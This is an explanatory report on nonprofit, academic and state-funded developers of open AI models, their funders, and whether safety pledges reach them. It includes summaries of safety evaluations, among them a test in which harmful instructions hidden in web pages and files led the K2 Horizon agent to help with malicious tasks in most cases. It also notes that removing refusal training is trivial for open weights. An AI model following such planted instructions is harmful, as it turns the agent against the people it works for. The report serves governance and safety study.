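# Nonprofit, academic and state-funded developers of open AI models, and whether safety agreements can reach them

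## Who builds open models outside the big companies, and who pays for them?

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the best-known models and sell access to them. A smaller group of nonprofits, universities and state-funded institutes also trains models and gives them away. This group includes the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, the research group EleutherAI, a consortium of Swiss universities and two institutes in Abu Dhabi.

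The large companies have made voluntary public promises to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Customers, investors, courts and regulators give them some reason to keep those promises. Whether pledges, laws or funding terms could bind developers with little or nothing to sell depends first on who those developers are and who funds them.

### What a developer gives away

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model has learned. The program determines how the numbers are combined. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines, study it and alter it.

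Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes up to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next one, while an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, or problems with checkable solutions. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly in this second stage, which usually costs far less than the first.

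Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per weight for the prediction and about four for the correction. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. California's and New York's frontier AI laws set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

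That sum needs correcting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, to process each token. The largest model in K2 Horizon, a family that one of the Abu Dhabi institutes launched in September 2026, is labelled 375B-A23B. It has 375 billion weights and activates 23 billion of them, about 6%, for each token, according to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates. Processing a token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in an ordinary 23-billion-weight model, but the computer must still hold all 375 billion weights in memory.

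Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* gives Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples of open-weight models, so commercial developers release open models too. Its examples of fully open models, which it calls "open source", are the Swiss model Apertus and Ai2's Olmo.

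A model's checkpoints, data and code matter to anyone who wants to know why it behaves as it does. When Ai2 introduced Olmicro, a suite of five small models, in November 2026, it complained that researchers often get only the final weights. Olmicro's users can go back to a checkpoint, change the training recipe from there and compare the results.

Developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, change it overnight or switch it off, but it has no such control over downloaded copies. Deleting a model from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, only stops further downloads from that page. Developers can't rely on the licence to withdraw a model either. IFM, the institute behind K2 Horizon, chose the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is irrevocable.

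People also make new versions of the open models they download. A year after Apertus came out, Swissinfo counted more than four million downloads, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. EleutherAI puts downloads of its own models at over 100 million. Downloads overstate use, since one person or automated system can fetch the same file many times. But withdrawing a model would mean reaching everyone who has a copy, so any restraint on an open release has to take effect before publication.

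### The developers and their paymasters

"Noncommercial developer" here means a nonprofit, university or state-funded institute that trains models and releases them. The type covers organisations with very different resources.

Ai2 is the largest of the American nonprofits. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and it had roughly 200 staff when GeekWire reported the departure of chief executive Ali Farhadi. Allen's company Vulcan funded the institute at first, and his estate did later. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that grew out of Allen's instructions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia also back a $152 million, five-year project there. Even so, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard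 to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Philanthropic funders have to justify this work against other good uses of their money, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

EleutherAI is much smaller, with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open reproduction of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, later told US senators that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was stifling innovation. In early 2022 the group published GPT-NeoX-20B, which it says was for a time the world's largest open-source language model.

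EleutherAI became a nonprofit in early 2023. The NonProfit Times reported that this allowed it to take funds from two for-profit companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Decoder also listed the cloud operators CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva and the investor Nat Friedman as backers at that time. Since then, EleutherAI has shifted from building ever larger models to studying models and developing open datasets, evaluation tools and safeguards for open-weight models. Its influence now comes more from what others build with its tools than from its own models.

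The state often supports university developers by giving them computer time. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, under the name Swiss AI Initiative. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Apertus 1.5 appeared in July 2026. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reported that its successor, due in 2027, was already being trained on thousands of graphics processors in the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, and that it would be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. Lavrovsky concedes that not everyone agrees with giving one project so much of the public machine.

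BigScience, which produced the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022, was even more loosely organised. It was a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, organised by Hugging Face, and it relied mainly on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Members of EleutherAI also contributed. BLOOM's weights are still available although the workshop has ended, so anyone with a demand about the model today would have to work out whether to approach Hugging Face or some of the former participants.

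AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts existing models, among them Apertus, to the languages of Southeast Asia through its SEA-LION project. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team picked Apertus because research sometimes requires knowing exactly what data a model was trained on. A developer that adapts an existing model avoids most of the cost of pretraining and inherits whatever the original developer did or failed to do about safety.

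State control is most direct in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* notes that the council's secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the country's president. TII launched its Falcon models in 2023. In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, describes them as a national project and says the country should produce AI technology, not merely consume it. Recent Falcon models are small and specialised. The three launched in October 2026 include a 7-billion-parameter model for Emirati Arabic and a 1.6-billion-parameter model for transcribing speech. TII also runs a joint AI and robotics laboratory with Nvidia, according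 to WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026).

The other Abu Dhabi developer, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), belongs to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the Abu Dhabi government founded in 2019. IFM started in May 2025 and works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its K2 Horizon release consists of six fully open models, ranging from a 0.9-billion-parameter model for watches and glasses to a 375-billion-parameter flagship. MBZUAI calls it the largest fully open release so far. IFM's ambitions are clearly different from those of TII, whose current line consists of small Arabic models.

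| Developer | Type | Start | Size | Main source of money | Best-known open model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | US nonprofit | 2014 | About 200 staff | Fund for Science and Technology | Olmo (2024 onwards) | Apache 2.0 |
| EleutherAI | US nonprofit since 2023 | 2020 | 15 staff, plus volunteers | Companies and donors (2023) | GPT-NeoX-20B (2022), Pythia (2023) | Apache 2.0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Public university consortium | 2023 | Two universities and a computing centre | Swiss public funds and computer time | Apertus (2025; version 1.5, July 2026) | Apache 2.0 at first release |
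| BigScience | Temporary research workshop | 2021 | Over 1,000 participants | French public computer time; Hugging Face | BLOOM (2022) | Responsible AI License, with limits on use |
| AI Singapore | National research programme | 2017 | Several institutions | National Research Foundation | SEA-LION (2023 onwards) | Varies with the base model |
| TII | State research institute | 2020 | Several research centres | Abu Dhabi government, through ATRC | Falcon (2023 onwards) | Mostly TII's own licence, with a use policy |
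| IFM | Institute of a state-founded university | May 2025 | Three sites | MBZUAI | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | Apache 2.0 |

### Borderline cases

Legal form alone is not enough to classify developers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at $130 billion when it settled its new structure with regulators in October 2025. Yet the nonprofit's own activity shrank once the for-profit business existed, with expenses falling from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Investors can profit from OpenAI's models and customers pay for them, so for this report's purposes it behaves as a company. It is more useful to classify developers by whether outsiders can profit from their success and whether they live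 on sales or grants than by whether they are nonprofits.

By both tests Nous Research is a company, though it often appears beside EleutherAI in lists of independent open-model developers and encourages the comparison. One of its founders, Karan Malhotra, described it to a reporter as "a very serious research lab and an academic lab". Its funding, however, has come from investors. The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round* reports that Nous, founded in 2023, raised about $20 million in early investment, then $50 million in April 2025, almost all of it from Paradigm, a venture firm specialising in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) reported that this round valued the digital tokens Nous planned to issue at $1 billion. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026) reports that Nous raised another $90 million in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5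 billion, with Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. The same article puts annual revenue at about $36 million in mid-September, with more than $100 million forecast by the end of the year.

Nous Research's own pages are consistent with its being a for-profit company. It calls itself an "AI research company" and lists a billing platform among its products. The website for its software agent Hermes, Nous Research's *The Agent That Grows With You* (2026), offers subscriptions at $20, $100 and $200 a month under the name "Nous Research, Inc." The "Inc." alone proves little, since American nonprofits incorporate too. Venture rounds at a stated valuation are much stronger evidence.

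Nous Research is therefore not a noncommercial developer, although it is often cited as an example of one that commercial pressure cannot affect. But that pressure does not necessarily make Nous more cautious. When it announced Hermes 4, its 2025 model family, it advertised models "unencumbered by censorship". Customers who choose a model because it refuses less are unlikely to reward the company for adding refusals.

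In Abu Dhabi, related organisations are hard to tell apart. The Falcon Foundation is a nonprofit that promotes the open release of generative AI models, beginning with Falcon. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* describes its work as adapting Falcon to particular industries, providing open computing resources and bringing developers, universities, companies and officials together. TII trains the models, and the secretary-general of its parent, ATRC, spoke for the foundation at its launch. The article does not explain how the foundation and TII are legally connected, but nothing in it suggests that the foundation has a separate funder or an independent say over what TII trains, so an agreement with the foundation alone would probably bind the wrong party.

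IFM is a partner of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 and MBZUAI launched an earlier IFM model, K2 Think, in September 2025. WAM credits K2 Horizon to IFM and MBZUAI, and lists Compass, a platform of G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, among the services that offer it. G42 therefore helps distribute the models, but that does not make it IFM's owner. How much of IFM's computing or money comes from G42 would matter a good deal to anyone trying to influence the institute through its suppliers.

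### The pressures on companies, and where they weaken

Courts usually cannot enforce a voluntary safety promise. When companies keep such promises, they do so partly because of outside pressure from customers, investors, liability and the need for access to markets. Each of these pressures can also make companies less cautious.

Paying customers have influence over an AI supplier because they can leave. A bank, for example, wants assurance that the service will not leak data or embarrass it, and the supplier loses income if that assurance fails. Noncommercial developers have users, but few who pay. The canton of Ticino is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus, and its migration office needs accuracy and strong data protection. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had kept Apertus out of client projects because it found the model not yet ready. A team that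 wants people to use its work will listen to both, but it loses no sale when Liip holds back. The users Swissinfo interviewed talked about translation, privacy and faithfulness to sources, not dangerous capabilities. IFM is more commercial than the Swiss developers, since it aims its flagship model at businesses and offers it through commercial cloud services.

Investors can replace a company's managers or refuse further money, and they stand to lose if a scandal lowers the company's value. They also want growth, which gives them a reason to favour early release. Ai2, EleutherAI and the universities have no shareholders, but their funders hold a comparable power, perhaps a greater one where a single foundation or government provides most of the money. Ai2's main backer has already used it to favour applied AI over costly model research, though that decision was about research priorities,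 not risk. A state funder may have different priorities. Al Bannai said at the October launch that having the capability in the country brings "real freedom" to develop it further and set national priorities. A funder that values an institute for its independence has little to gain from outside limits on what it publishes.

Liability is a real threat to companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The suit rests on consumer-protection law and concerns a public service that OpenAI itself runs. A developer that publishes weights for others to run is further from the eventual harm, and law written for trade applies less easily to one that charges nothing. Ai2 is an established American institution with assets and a public demonstration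 site, so a court could easily reach it. EleutherAI has far less to lose in damages, a disbanded workshop has nothing to lose, and a foreign state institute may be able to claim immunity.

Governments can also shut a company out of a market or delay its entry. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet and approved preview access customer by customer, according to press reports summarised in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Such an order works because OpenAI earns money from each customer and controls each connection. Access can't be staged this way once a model's weights are on a public site, because the first person to download them can pass them to everyone else.

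Noncommercial developers that want public bodies to use their work still worry about being excluded from a market. The Apertus team designed its model with data-protection rules and the European Union's AI Act in mind, and TII signed the safety commitments that governments gathered from AI developers in Seoul in 2024. But the same pressure on companies can also lead others to start developing models, and it doesn't reach these new developers. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, said Switzerland builds its own model because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. The Swiss newspaper Blick gave the example of Anthropic suspending its model Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls.

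## Have any of these developers signed a safety pledge?

Of the noncommercial developers described above, only TII has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge that the British and South Korean governments collected at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Large AI companies also coordinate through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and through an accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

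### What the pledges require, and who can join

Sixteen organisations signed at Seoul, and four companies joined later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The original signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In this framework, a developer sets out in advance which severe risks it will test for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. In the extreme case, signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model. They also promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly what their models can do, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

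These promises are voluntary and cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so they require little of a signatory that builds only small models. Signatories also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to give them details too sensitive to publish. Anthropic and Mistral are separate from their home governments, but TII belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so this part of the pledge adds little outside scrutiny of TII.

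Companies run the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association founded in 2023, by paying its fees and sitting on its board through their representatives. For membership, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer applying in October 2026 would therefore need a model better than any already in wide use in October 2025.

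A member of the Frontier Model Forum must also show that it has the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* adds that it must publish guidelines for evaluating risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support outside safety research and contribute money for at least three years. Ai2 or a university could probably meet the safety conditions with some effort. The requirement for expertise and resources is much harder for them to meet, and a small nonprofit would struggle to justify the fees to its donors.

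The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed it, and co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board oversees this work. The accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

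The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's opening, which refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Ai2 and EleutherAI are American, but neither is a company or trains frontier models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls, evidently not counting Ai2 as one.

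### TII and G42 after Seoul

The UK government singled out TII and the Chinese developer Zhipu when it announced the Seoul commitments in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). It then listed all sixteen signatories, which it called companies. In the same announcement, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its large language models. The other signatory from Abu Dhabi was G42, the technology company that works with IFM.

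G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline. G42 (2025) announced a four-member governance board, internal audits, a yearly external review and a public transparency report. The company also launched a public leaderboard that rates models on cyber, chemical and biological risks. It is unclear whether the transparency report and the reviews followed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, quotes G42's thresholds. A model would reach the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. The cyber threshold, capabilities that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", is much vaguer and might describe almost any competent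 coding model. If a model reaches a threshold, G42 must apply stronger safeguards and define a more advanced threshold. G42's announcement also mentioned a threshold for autonomous decision-making, but METR lists only biology and cybersecurity.

METR checked twelve published frameworks for nine elements, including protection of weights and conditions for halting development. G42's framework was one of six that had all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This is a respectable result for a much less prominent company, but METR recorded only whether each element was present, and it had advised G42 on the framework. G42's executive committee approves any changes, so the company can relax its thresholds without outside approval.

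TII appears not to have published a framework. METR's December 2025 list omits it, as does *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the signatories that had kept the promise to publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories without a framework. METR's list has twelve signatories, and the eight missing from it are 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, TII and Zhipu. But METR notes in a footnote that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which reduces the number to six. TII could have a similar document that these surveys missed, but none has been found.

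Many companies also did badly. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline, gave six of them an F and none higher than a B-minus. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises the results as six signatories meeting the commitments in full, four in part and six falling short. Mistral, which has customers and investors, missed the deadline too. TII's apparent failure therefore does not show that state institutes are worse at keeping promises than companies.

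TII could argue that it had nothing to report, because the commitments concern frontier models and its recent Falcon models are small. That is a reasonable defence for not testing every Falcon release for biological risks, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, since the promise to publish had a fixed date and did not exempt signatories that had fallen behind the frontier. Magic and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both published frameworks, though neither leads the field.

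The institute has continued to release models, including Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026. The announcement in MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) led with the models' accuracy, small size and first place on an Arabic leaderboard. It is unclear whether the technical reports or documentation for any later Falcon model refer to the Seoul commitments. TII does present safety as part of its work. Ray O. Johnson of TII told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design", and the magazine lists evaluation and deployment frameworks among the institute's activities. Some of that work might belong in a Seoul framework, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell what result would lead TII to withhold a model.

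G42's framework does little to bind other developers in Abu Dhabi. It covers G42's own models, and K2 Horizon was released by IFM and its university. G42's cloud subsidiary does offer K2 Horizon to customers, and the Seoul signatories made promises about deploying models as well as developing them. If K2 Horizon counted as a frontier model, one could argue that G42 should have assessed it before hosting it. But G42 could only have kept the model off its own service, and anyone could still have downloaded the weights elsewhere.

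### Why the others are absent

Ai2, EleutherAI, Nous Research, the Swiss AI Initiative and IFM are not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, and none signed the White House accord. They may have joined smaller or purely national schemes. None is known to have explained publicly why it did not sign the Seoul commitments, so the reasons can only be inferred from circumstantial evidence. Each possible reason calls for a different remedy. An invitation might be enough for a developer that was never asked to sign, while one without the staff to comply would need help, and one that objects to the terms would need different terms.

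Timing accounts for some of the absences. IFM started a year after the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the Swiss universities released Apertus only in 2025. But Ai2 and EleutherAI had both published models by the time of the summit. The British government described the signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which suggests that the organisers were looking for large firms. They made exceptions for TII and later for the start-up Magic. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials were still adding names in February 2025. A nonprofit could presumably have asked to sign, but it is not known whether any did.

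Eligibility is a much better explanation for their absence from the other two arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum's capability test would exclude EleutherAI, which no longer tries to build the largest models, and almost certainly Ai2 and the Swiss universities. IFM is the most likely to pass, if independent tests confirm its claims about K2 Horizon. The White House accord is an agreement among American companies, so IFM and the Swiss universities had no obvious place in it.

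Lack of staff is a plausible obstacle for a group as small as EleutherAI. The controls in the White House accord call for people to monitor the models, an internal team to check their work and an outside auditor, which could occupy much of such a group's staff. A Seoul framework is less demanding. METR includes Naver's among the twelve even though it finds no capability thresholds in it. A nonprofit could also ask for help writing a framework, as G42 had from METR and SaferAI, another organisation that assesses AI risk management.

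Testing a model costs more than writing a safety policy. The developer has to bring out the model's full capabilities, which may require specialists in biology or computer security. It may also have to run trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't. An organisation that publishes one large model every year or two would rarely need to do this. Ai2 could afford a modest version, and IFM, which trains much larger models, certainly could. TII had the backing of a wealthy state and still seems to have missed the deadline. A lack of staff therefore explains little, except at EleutherAI and perhaps Nous Research.

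Signatories to the Seoul commitments may publish model weights, so an objection in principle to the commitments would have to be about something other than openness. The security clauses apply to proprietary and unreleased weights. In the announcement of the pledge, Aaraj promised open models, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, praised the company's open model Llama 3.

The promise not to deploy a model that remains too dangerous nonetheless restricts open developers more than closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private might bring a risky model back under its threshold by filtering requests and suspending accounts. Developers who publish their weights give up that option, so the same threshold would more often rule out a release. The White House accord suits open developers even less, because it requires monitoring during deployment.

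Some of the absent developers might resist such a rule. EleutherAI's founders disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3, and Nous Research advertises models that refuse less. But a developer could hold either position and still accept a threshold for biological weapons. EleutherAI now develops safeguards for open-weight models, so it takes at least some of these dangers seriously. Nous Research's marketing is stronger evidence of reluctance, but Nous is a company, so readers can infer little from it about nonprofits.

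### Whether one outsider can undo the restraint of the rest

Suppose a company finds that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and decides not to release it. The company loses sales, but everyone benefits from the lower risk as long as would-be attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. If an institute that hasn't signed the pledge then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the company has given up income and the public is no safer. A company that expects this has less reason to hold its model back, and its investors have a good argument for releasing it.

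This is usually called the free-rider problem, after people who enjoy a benefit that others provide. Unlike an ordinary free rider, who leaves the benefit intact for everyone else, an outsider who releases an equivalent model removes the protection that the company's restraint had created.

Let H(c) be the expected harm when the best model attackers can freely use has capability c. Suppose the company's model has capability s, and the best model already available to attackers has capability o. If s is greater than o, keeping the company's model from attackers prevents H(s) − H(o) of harm. Otherwise it prevents none. Each stronger open model raises o, which reduces the harm the company can prevent by withholding its model. The formula simplifies by treating capability as a single number, though a model can be weak at coding and dangerous in biology.

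Some companies' frameworks take into account what other developers' open models already make possible. In the versions that METR quotes, Meta sets its thresholds by whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another developer's open model already enables the same scenario, the threshold may not apply to Meta's model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) similarly describes frameworks as especially valuable where a model adds to existing risk and is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

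OpenAI's lower biological and chemical threshold measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so an outside developer's new release doesn't change either company's duties. With a fixed baseline, a company may keep withholding a model after the restriction has stopped protecting anyone. A moving baseline is worse, because two developers could each cite the other's latest release to justify their next one, and the available capability would keep rising without either of them crossing its own threshold.

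The free-rider argument also does not apply to much of what signatories promise, because those measures concern harm from a company's own systems. Protecting unreleased weights from theft is useful whether or not an institute in Abu Dhabi has signed anything. The same is true of the promise in the White House accord that models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of model, even if the company never plans to release it.

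Pledges about release also have some value while outsiders lag behind. The Seoul commitments cover frontier models, which by definition few others have matched. If an equivalent open model takes a year to appear, withholding the company's model gives software makers a year to repair security flaws and health authorities a year to prepare. The argument that restraint is useless therefore gets weaker as the lag grows from weeks to years. IFM's claims for K2 Horizon matter because a developer that rarely trains near the frontier can do little to undermine the pledge.

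For now, other companies probably weaken the pledges more than nonprofits and universities do. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish capable open-weight models and did not sign at Seoul, while Mistral and Zhipu signed but published no framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on a July 2026 review for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have the most detailed frameworks, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. If Ai2 or IFM signed today, it would be committing to standards that the leading companies have already loosened for themselves.

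## What safeguards do they apply of their own accord?

Most of these developers do some safety work that no pledge requires. Ai2 and IFM test how often their models comply with harmful requests. The Swiss universities remove personal data and toxic text from their training material, and EleutherAI has trained models on data stripped of much of the text about dangerous biology. BigScience and TII include rules on use in their licences. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them, and some of these measures withstand retraining much better than others.

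### Tests and refusal training

Ai2 tested Olmo 3, its model family of late 2025, on ten public safety benchmarks. Most contain harmful requests, often included in a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round the model's training, and a model scores well by refusing. Others penalise biased answers or the refusal of harmless requests. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the ten was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. A model scores well by getting the answers wrong. WMDP is probably the most relevant of the ten for an open model, because the knowledge stays in the weights even after someone removes the model's tendency to refuse.

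Ai2's safety reporting has improved since OLMo 2. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports on model evaluations, criticised the documentation of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for giving a single average over six safety datasets and for including no risk assessment or process for reporting flaws. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published separate results for each of ten safety benchmarks, but none of them covers agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks.

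Refusal training reduced Olmo 3's unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a separate study, compared twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.9% for the finished Instruct model, which answers directly, and to 7.6% for the Think model, which reasons at length first. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 9.8% for Instruct and 15.3% for Think.

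The finished models were less safe than some earlier checkpoints. After the first round of fine-tuning, the Instruct model had unsafe rates of 3.0% and 4.8% on the two benchmarks. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised those rates, and the last stage only partly reversed the increase. Outsiders could discover this only because Ai2 publishes its checkpoints. Ai2 also publishes the base model, so anyone who wants Olmo 3 without its refusals can download that.

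IFM released the weights of K2 Horizon in September 2026 and published safety results in November. The model card from the release, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists eighteen capability results and no safety results. The safety results appeared in the technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) by IFM's K2 Team. It is unclear whether the team had finished the tests before the release, but early users had no safety results to consult.

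The K2 Team tested each of the six models in ordinary chat with 16,458 English prompts, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flagship averaged 0.976 on plainly harmful requests and 0.918 against jailbreaks. Its lowest score for any type of harmful request was 0.760, for help with cyberattacks. It also refused about half of the prompts in the two hardest sets of harmless questions, which resemble dangerous ones.

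These scores partly reflect a choice about how cautious the model should be. K2-V2, IFM's previous model, resisted jailbreaks better (0.967) but did much worse at answering harmless requests (0.637, against 0.800 for K2 Horizon). IFM's technical report *K2-V2* (2025) gave that model an overall safety score of 86.41%, while the November report gives it 0.901 on a different set of tests. Readers therefore can't rank developers by comparing averages from separate reports.

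K2 Horizon did much worse as an agent. The team gave it 254 malicious tasks in sealed test environments, and in 41.7% of them it gave at least partly usable help towards the harmful goal. The figures for three open models from Chinese companies were 28.4% for GLM-5.2, 34.6% for Kimi K3 and 41.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 40 of the tasks, the testers hid harmful instructions in web pages, files or other material that the agent would come across while doing an innocent job. K2 Horizon gave at least partly usable help in 25 of these (62.5%), and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24 each, so commercial developers haven't solved this problem either.

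The K2 Team concluded that these results do not support leaving any of the six models to work unattended or with broad powers. This is frank, given that the family was built for agent work and its model card lists "frontier-class agentic performance" first among its highlights. Real attackers may do better than the tests suggest, because the team used fixed prompts, ran each one once and did not let an attacker adjust to the model's answers.

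IFM also tested K2 Horizon on 200 hostile prompts about the UAE's government bodies, royal families, charities and critical infrastructure, and the model refused 99.5% of them. A state-funded institute has an obvious interest in such a test, though parts of it would matter in any country. The team excluded deception, persuasion and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its tests. For K2-V2, IFM had reported safe responses to over 97% of prompts about chemistry and biology. That figure shows how often the model refused, but not how much it could help an attacker who had removed the refusals. IFM would have to measure that too to meet a Seoul-style framework with a biological threshold.

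TII's documentation for Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model released in January 2026, concentrates on reasoning and efficiency. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety evaluation in the last appendix. The 3.1 million fine-tuning samples included safety examples, but the paper counts them under "other" with chat, instruction-following and tool use, so readers can't tell how many there were. TII's filters on this data mainly removed samples with wrong answers, missing reasoning or faulty code.

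The Swiss team put much of its effort into making its training data lawful. In the technical report *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and removing personal data and toxic text. They also adjusted the training objective so that the model would memorise less text word for word. They then trained Apertus to follow a charter of Swiss values and tested it for toxicity, bias and compliance with harmful requests. These measures suit a model meant for public administration, but most of them address privacy and copyright more than catastrophic misuse.

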